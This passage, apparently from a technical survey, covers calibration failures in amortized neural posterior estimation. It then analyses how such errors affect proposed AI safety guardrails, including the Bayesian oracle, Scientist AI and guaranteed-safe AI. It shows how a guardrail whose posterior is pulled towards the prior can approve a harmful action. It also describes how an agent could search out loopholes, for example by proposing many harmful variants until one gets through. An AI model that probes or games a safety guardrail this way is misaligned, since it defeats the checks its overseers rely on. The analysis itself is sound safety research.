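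The refinement steps usually maximize the objective of variational inference, so they need a computable, differentiable likelihood. They can also make a posterior too narrow. Suppose gravity and drag have a correlation of 0.9 in the exact posterior, but the approximating family treats them as independent. NPE's objective would give each parameter the correct standard deviation, but the variational objective shrinks it to √(1 − 0.9²) ≈ 0.44 of that value, and the 95% interval for gravity then covers only 61%. Refinement would close the amortization gap here but create severe overconfidence.

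MCMC avoids this problem because the draws from a long enough chain no longer depend on its starting point, so errors in the network affect only the running time. Starting several chains from different draws of the network's posterior also makes them more likely to reach every peak. But each chain must run step by step, while importance sampling can evaluate all its draws at once.

Both approaches lose much of the speed of amortization. *Training Variational Autoencoders with Buffered Stochastic Variational Inference* (2019) describes optimization for each observation as computationally demanding, which is why encoders replaced it. Testing the coverage of either method requires repeating the optimization or rerunning the chains for every test pair.

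### Inputs outside the training range

*Amortized Factor Inference Networks for Posterior Inference* gives the clearest recent comparison of these options. Its network was trained on problems with up to 256 data points and 16 unknowns. Its 90% intervals had the low coverage noted earlier, 57% and 74%, on problems with 384 to 1,024 data points and with 24 to 64 unknowns.

Coverage was 91% on a separate set of 64 problems with 320 to 400 data points, slightly beyond the training sizes, so the failure doesn't begin at the edge of the training range. A user therefore can't assume that good coverage just outside that range will continue for larger problems.

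The likelihoods in this study are simple formulas, so the researchers could also compare the network with importance sampling, a fresh variational fit and MCMC. The table shows the distance of each posterior from a long MCMC reference, where lower is better, and the time per problem:

| Method | 400 or 512 data points: error | Time | 24 or 32 unknowns: error | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 0.027 | 0.02 s | 0.031 | 0.02 s |
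| Network with importance sampling | 0.0013 | 0.25 s | 0.024 | 0.24 s |
| Variational fit | 0.0025 | 32 s | 0.042 | 27 s |
| MCMC | 0.0025 | 95 s | 0.012 | 308 s |

With extra data points, importance sampling cut the error by a factor of 20 in a quarter of a second, so a coverage test with 1,000 pairs would take about four minutes. With extra unknowns, it helped much less, and the error in the covariance rose from 0.23 to 0.32. MCMC was the most accurate in that case but took over 1,000 times as long. These MCMC times come from the slower of two implementations that the study used elsewhere, so the real difference in speed is probably smaller. Each column is based on only six runs.

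Even within the training range, importance sampling did not always help. With 4,096 draws, the 90% intervals contained the true value only 87% of the time, about the same as without it. On problems with 16 unknowns and a single data point, a quarter of the cases failed a standard check for extremely uneven weights, even with 500 million draws. The weights may be uneven because the network's Gaussian posteriors have much thinner tails than some of the priors.

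### Adversarial perturbations

A network can give a wrong estimate for an input that looks ordinary. Suppose an estimated posterior mean is a weighted sum of 10,000 data values, each with a weight of size w and noise of standard deviation 1. Random noise mostly cancels and typically moves the sum by 100w. Shifting every value by 0.05 in the direction that raises the sum moves it by 500w, five times as much, though the shift is too small to notice in any single value.

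An adversarial perturbation exposes an error when it changes the network's posterior much more than the exact one. If the exact posterior mean uses the same weights as the network's, it moves too, and the network's shift is correct. Networks can learn excessive sensitivity to particular perturbations because random simulated noise almost never lines up with them, so the sensitivity has little effect on the training loss or on expected coverage.

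Dax and colleagues built inputs of this kind to make DINGO produce wrong posteriors. The sample efficiency fell to about 0.01%, or ten effective samples out of 100,000. That is too few to recover the correct posterior, but an efficiency this low is a clear sign that something is wrong, and the astronomer can then fall back on a conventional sampler. This check requires a computable likelihood.

### When the simulator is wrong

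A simulator is misspecified if it does not describe the process that generated the real data. This can cause two separate errors. The exact posterior under the simulator may be misleading, and the network may approximate that posterior poorly because it was not trained on similar data. The methods above can at best correct the second error.

For example, suppose the simulator assumes measurement noise with standard deviation 1, but the real noise has standard deviation 2. With a flat prior and a single measurement, the nominal 95% interval covers the true parameter 67% of the time. This can happen even when the network reproduces the exact posterior and the importance weights are all equal. With 100 measurements, the problem would be easy to spot, because the real measurements would scatter twice as widely as data simulated from the fitted parameters.

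Low sample efficiency can reveal some misspecification. When Dax and colleagues ran DINGO on detector noise that contained a glitch and no signal, the efficiency was about 0.001%. With 100,000 draws, that is one effective sample, the lowest possible value. For the real event GW200129, the efficiency was 0.1% with one waveform model and 0.4% with the other. The data for this event contain a glitch, and the black holes' orbit may have a strong wobble that neither model describes well.

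A low efficiency doesn't identify the cause, however. For another event, the efficiency on the same data was 15.2% with one waveform model and 0.2% with the other. Dax and colleagues call low efficiency a useful heuristic for identifying unfamiliar data, and the evidence doesn't support a much stronger claim.

When no likelihood is available, one can compare the summaries of the real data with those of the simulations. If a summary network has ten outputs that behave like independent standard Gaussians on simulated data, the sum of their squares exceeds 23 in only 1% of simulations. A real observation with a sum of 60 is clearly unlike the training data. Schmitt and colleagues developed a detector along these lines in 2023. It takes almost no computation, but it can't detect differences in features of the data that the summary network discards.

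The simplest way to make a network more robust is to widen its training simulations, though this works only for changes that someone has thought of and can simulate. The noise in gravitational-wave detectors drifts during an observing run, so a network trained on noise from the first weeks may later be applied to data with unfamiliar noise. *Adapting to noise distribution shifts in flow-based gravitational-wave inference* (2022) trains a network on synthetic noise spectra to prepare it for this drift. Importance sampling with this network had a median efficiency of 36.8% on 37 events, though with a simpler waveform model and a narrower range of masses than in the study of 42 events.

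Domain adaptation uses unlabelled real data instead. During training, an extra loss pushes the summaries of real and simulated data towards the same distribution, so that real inputs resemble those the inference network was trained on. Olischläger and colleagues point to several such methods from 2023 to 2026, and to a 2025 evaluation by Elsemüller and colleagues which showed that the alignment changes the target of inference to the posterior for an adjusted version of the observed data. This is useful if the real and simulated data differ because of an unmodelled nuisance such as detector noise. But if they differ because the real objects have parameters other than those most likely under the prior, forcing the summaries to match can erase the difference that the scientist wants to measure.

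Mishra and colleagues (2026) also train on real data, but with a self-consistency loss. By Bayes' rule, the ratio p(x | θ)p(θ)/q(θ | x) has the same value for every θ if q is the exact posterior. The loss penalizes variation in this ratio and can be computed without the true parameters of the real observations. The ratio is the importance weight described earlier, so the method in effect trains the network to need less reweighting on the data it will be used on. The method requires a likelihood, either computed or estimated by another network. It trains the network towards the exact posterior under the given simulator, so it can correct poor extrapolation but not errors from a simulator with the wrong noise.

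## Neural inference engines in AI safety proposals

Some AI safety proposals would use a neural network to decide whether an AI agent may act. The network would approximate Bayesian inference over theories of how the world works, much as NPE does over a simulator's parameters, and estimate the probability that an action causes harm. An overconfident estimate could allow a dangerous action, and even an estimate that errs towards caution could do so.

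### The Bayesian oracle

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a guardrail, a program that blocks an agent's suggested action if it is too likely to cause harm. Several theories can fit the data equally well but predict different probabilities of harm. If the correct theory predicts harm and most of the others don't, averaging their predictions can hide the danger, so the guardrail uses the plausible theory that predicts the highest probability of harm.

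Let hᵢ(x) be the probability of harm from action x under theory i. Rank the theories by posterior probability, and keep each one that has at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and all the theories above it. Call this set S_α, the true theory i\*, and its prior probability P(i\*). If α is less than δP(i\*), then with probability at least 1 − δ, at all times and for all actions,

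$$h_{i^*}(x)\;\le\;\max_{i\in S_\alpha} h_i(x)$$

The proof relies on exact Bayesian updating, under which the inverse of the true theory's posterior probability never rises on average as data arrive. The chance that this posterior probability ever falls below δP(i\*) is therefore at most δ. As long as it stays above that level, it exceeds α and the true theory remains in the set. The result holds even if the distribution of the data changes over time. For independent, identically distributed data, a simpler bound uses only the theory with the highest product of posterior and harm probability, but it holds only after an unspecified amount of data.

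Both bounds assume that the true theory has a nonzero prior probability and that the posterior is exact. The first also requires a very small α if there are many theories. If the prior halves with every bit needed to describe a theory, a true theory of 100 bits has a prior of about 10⁻³⁰, and for δ = 5%, α must be below 4 × 10⁻³². No practical sampler would draw theories that improbable. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that approximating the set is much harder than approximating the posterior.

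The test of the guardrails used a simulated gambling machine with ten levers, which explodes if a reward exceeds a threshold. With only 1,024 candidate theories, the posterior could be computed exactly. A guardrail that averaged over theories prevented all explosions when the permitted risk was low, but allowed many when the permitted risk was higher. The worst-case guardrail blocked almost everything when α was small and usually underestimated the harm from dangerous actions when α was large.

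This test used an exact posterior, so its results don't show the effect of a network's errors. Bengio and colleagues suggest amortized inference as a plausible way to estimate the posterior and search for pessimistic theories in realistic problems. They list the effect of approximation error as an open problem, including the possibility that an agent learns to find loopholes in the risk estimate.

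### Scientist AI

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) extend the idea to a general system called Scientist AI, which answers questions but pursues no goals of its own. Its world model generates theories in proportion to their posterior probability, with a prior that favours short descriptions. Its inference machine then answers questions by approximating an average over those theories. One use they propose is as a guardrail for AI agents.

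For the world model, they suggest generative flow networks (GFlowNets), which build an object step by step and learn to produce each object with probability proportional to a given score, here the prior times the likelihood. The inference machine can train on synthetic examples from the world model, so only computation limits the amount of training data.

The proposal addresses one cause of overconfidence. Ordinary training can assign all the probability to one of several equally good explanations, whereas the Bayesian objective rewards covering all of them. But a GFlowNet has to find the good theories first. NPE trains on parameters drawn from the prior, so a theory with 1% prior probability would appear in about 1% of its examples. A GFlowNet can score only the theories it tries. Bengio and colleagues compare it to someone searching for mountains with only an altimeter. They propose supplying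 all known human theories as candidates. This ensures that the system considers those theories, but it could still miss better ones.

They call the error left by limited training "computational uncertainty" and propose to estimate it and use a stricter harm threshold where it is large. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), a later formal statement from LawZero, the nonprofit Bengio founded, still leaves the measurement of this uncertainty to future work. Bengio and colleagues require a training objective whose only optimum is the exact posterior, and they assume that the network converges to it on the questions it will face. Under that assumption, they prove that the share of questions with a highly confident network answer but no such confidence in the exact posterior goes to zero. They note that after any finite amount of training,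 rare questions with overconfident answers may remain.

### What guaranteed-safe AI requires

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple and colleagues, 2024) sets out a broader framework for these proposals. A guaranteed-safe system needs a world model, a specification of what counts as safe, and a verifier that gives a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification. The world model can be a distribution over theories, approximated by a neural network. According to the paper, this approximation should converge to the true posterior as the network grows or trains for longer.

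The paper ranks verifiers from level 0, with no quantitative guarantee, to level 10, with a proof that people can read and check. Inference that is correct only in the limit of unlimited computation is level 6. According to the paper, strong guarantees require level 8 or above. Level 8 requires a bound on what remains unchecked after a finite time, and level 9 requires a sound upper bound on the probability of failure.

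NPE's guarantee for unlimited simulations is too weak by this standard, and the known convergence rates don't provide a usable bound either. Conformal calibration gives a finite-sample guarantee, but only for average coverage, so it doesn't bound the risk of a particular action.

### How a conservative posterior can approve a harmful action

Suppose a guardrail averages over two theories and blocks any action with an estimated harm probability above 1%. Under one theory, the action has a 50% chance of causing harm, and under the other it is harmless. The harmful theory has a prior probability of 1%, but a warning sign has appeared that is about five times as likely under this theory, which raises its posterior probability to 5%. The true risk is 0.05 × 50% = 2.5%, so the guardrail should block the action.

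Now suppose balancing pulls the network's estimates towards the prior, as it is meant to. The network then gives the harmful theory a probability of 1.5% instead of 5%, so the estimated risk is 0.75% and the action passes.

A coverage test would not reveal the problem. Say the sign appears in 10% of simulated cases, and that without it the network gives the harmful theory 0.94%, where the exact figure is 0.56%. The smallest credible regions then have the following coverage:

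| Stated level | Theories in the region | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 98.5% | Harmless theory only | 99% |
| 98.5% to 99.06% | Both if the sign appears, otherwise harmless only | 99.5% |
| Above 99.06% | Both | 100% |

The estimator is conservative at every credibility level, but it approves an action with 2.5 times the permitted risk. An estimator that put too much weight on the sign and assigned the harmful theory a probability of 10% would have blocked the action.

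For a guardrail that compares the average risk across hypotheses with a threshold, the cautious error is to overestimate harm. This may require either a wider or a narrower posterior, because pulling the posterior towards the prior lowers the estimated risk when the evidence points to danger and raises it when the evidence is reassuring. The usual argument for conservative posteriors is that excluding a true hypothesis does more harm than keeping a false one, but this kind of guardrail doesn't exclude hypotheses.

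The oracle's worst-case rule handles this example better. For δ = 5%, α must be below 0.05%, so the harmful theory stays in the set and the bound is 50% whether the theory's estimated probability is 5% or 1.5%. However, the rule also blocks the action when the sign is absent and the true risk is only 0.28%. It gives no protection if the network misses the harmful theory altogether.

Bengio and colleagues (2026) propose a safety margin. If the estimate is within some known distance of the exact probability, the guardrail can subtract that distance from its threshold. Here the error is 1.75 percentage points, more than the 1% threshold itself, so a margin large enough to cover it would block every action. A margin is useful only if the error has been measured and is small compared with the permitted risk.

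The proposed guardrail compares the odds of harm with and without the action, but this doesn't remove the error. Suppose the risk of harm is 0.1% under both theories if the agent does not act, and remains 0.1% under the harmless theory if it does. The action then multiplies the odds of harm by about 27, but the network's estimate is about 9. A guardrail that allows up to a tenfold increase would approve the action.

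### Whether more computation removes the error

In the 2025 proposal, Bengio and colleagues argue that more computation makes Scientist AI more accurate, because its training objective has a single correct solution and its synthetic data can be generated without limit. By contrast, they say, the accuracy of networks that imitate human answers depends on how much real data exists. Experiments with NPE support part of the argument, since using fresh simulations removes the narrowing of posteriors caused by training repeatedly on the same simulated pairs.

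But a particular decision can be wrong even when the average error is very small. In the example, the expected KL divergence from the exact posterior to the network's estimate is only about 0.003 nats, because the warning sign is uncommon and the harmful theory is improbable even when the sign appears. Training could easily stop with an error of that size. Bengio and colleagues (2026) require that questions about harm have a non-negligible weight in training, which would make such errors count for more in the objective. The rare cases within those questions would also have to receive some of that weight.

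The 2026 safety theorem bounds the probability that training produces a network whose errors combine to cause a serious harm, such as escape from human oversight. It excludes honest, uncoordinated mistakes due to limited data or computation. Bengio and colleagues argue that such a harm would take many coordinated errors, and that these patterns are rare among networks with the same training loss. For example, if 10,000 safety judgments each had an independent 1% chance of being wrong in the dangerous direction, the chance that all were wrong would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. The theorem itself doesn't assume independence.

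A posterior pulled towards the prior doesn't fit neatly into either category. It needs no hidden goal, but its errors are correlated, because underweighting one theory lowers the estimated harm of every action that is dangerous under that theory. These errors also add little to the training loss. The paper acknowledges that its argument weakens if the loss barely penalizes dangerous errors. The dispute seems to depend on whether this is so, and the paper gives no experiments that would settle it.

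Bengio and colleagues also suggest that starting the network with every probability near 50% makes it less likely to underestimate harm. This would help a guardrail that sets a fixed limit on the probability of harm, because such a guardrail would block almost every action at first. But their own guardrail limits only how much an action raises the odds of harm. An untrained network would give about the same odds with and without the action, so a guardrail that allows up to a tenfold increase would approve almost everything. Even with a fixed limit, the protection may not last, because a network may learn that harm is rare before it learns which signs predict it, and would then behave as in the example.

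### What one can test inside the world model

If a world model can generate data, testers can also check its inference machine in the same way as an amortized posterior. They draw a theory, simulate a situation and its outcome, and compare the outcome with the machine's answer. For a guardrail, they should group cases by estimated risk and compare the predicted probability of harm with how often harm occurs in each group. In the example, 10,000 simulated cases would include about 1,000 with the warning sign. The network would predict 7 or 8 harmful outcomes among those, but about 25 would occur.

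Without the grouping, the test could miss the error completely. Over all 10,000 cases, the network predicts about 50 harmful outcomes, which is the correct number, because its overestimates in cases without the sign cancel its underestimates in cases with it. Average coverage can hide failures on rare observations in the same way.

Another test checks whether a system's answers are consistent. Scientist AI can estimate the probability of harm directly or by averaging over possible explanations, and the two answers should agree. *Latent Coherence* (2026) examines whether current language models have this property without special training. Agreement is necessary for both answers to be right, but it doesn't show that they are. In the example, a direct answer of 0.75% agrees with 1.5% × 50% even if the 1.5% is wrong.

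*AI and World Models* (2026) argues that checking a Bayesian inference is easier than producing one, because Monte Carlo integration can verify the calculation. This is plausible for an average over theories the system has already found, but the check is less helpful for theories it has missed, since importance weights can look perfect even when the samples leave out half of the posterior.

All these tests assume the world model is right. Fresh synthetic data have the same limit, because a network trained on them can reproduce the consequences of a wrong theory very accurately. Amortized networks have also lost coverage on problems much larger than those they trained on, and a guardrail for increasingly capable agents would have to handle situations unlike its training examples.

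The agent itself can make the tests unrepresentative. If the guardrail wrongly approves one in 1,000 harmful actions, and its errors are independent, an agent that proposes 1,000 harmful variants has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. The average error rate is therefore a poor guide when the agent is searching for errors.

The posterior over theories is also difficult to test. The 2026 Predictor trains on one fixed dataset and is amortized over questions, whereas an NPE network takes the data as input. Testing how well the training procedure recovers theories from other datasets would therefore require retraining the Predictor on each one, as with sequential NPE. Adding hypothetical observations to a question avoids retraining, but it tests only how the network updates from what it has already learned from its training data.

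### From a few parameters to discrete theories

Most of the evidence on overconfidence comes from simulators with a few continuous parameters. Theories are discrete, and there are about 4 × 10¹⁸ of them even if each specifies only which of ten variables directly cause which others, without loops. A network can estimate a continuous posterior more easily because nearby parameter values usually have similar densities. But changing one causal link can completely change a theory's predictions, so results about smooth posteriors may not carry over to theories.

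Coverage is also harder to interpret for discrete theories. A credible region has to include or exclude each theory as a whole, so even the exact posterior can have coverage well above the stated level. In the example, its 95% region has 99% coverage. With trillions of theories, the region may be too large to list. A more practical approach is to test the probabilities of individual statements, such as that one variable causes another, and of the harms that depend on them.

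Researchers have built amortized estimators for causal structures. *GFlowNets for AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* (Jain, Deleu and colleagues, 2023) describes how GFlowNets can approximate a posterior over causal models and use it to choose experiments. *DCD-PFN* (2026) trains a network on synthetic datasets from many different causal models, so it can be applied directly to a new dataset. To make the task easier, the network first learns a posterior over each variable's Markov blanket, the smallest set of other variables that contains all the information about it. DCD-PFN is closer to NPE than the 2026 Predictor is, and a tester could check its calibration on new synthetic datasets without retraining.

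These methods show that amortized inference over discrete structures is possible, but they are weak evidence that it would be reliable enough for a guardrail. *Amortized Causal Discovery with Prior-Fitted Networks* (2025) calls the theoretical properties of fully amortized approaches "poorly understood". Its method uses a network only to estimate likelihoods and leaves the search for a causal graph to a conventional optimizer with known guarantees. Bengio and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that researchers had tried their proposed inference methods only on short theories in particular domains, using networks much smaller than frontier AI models.
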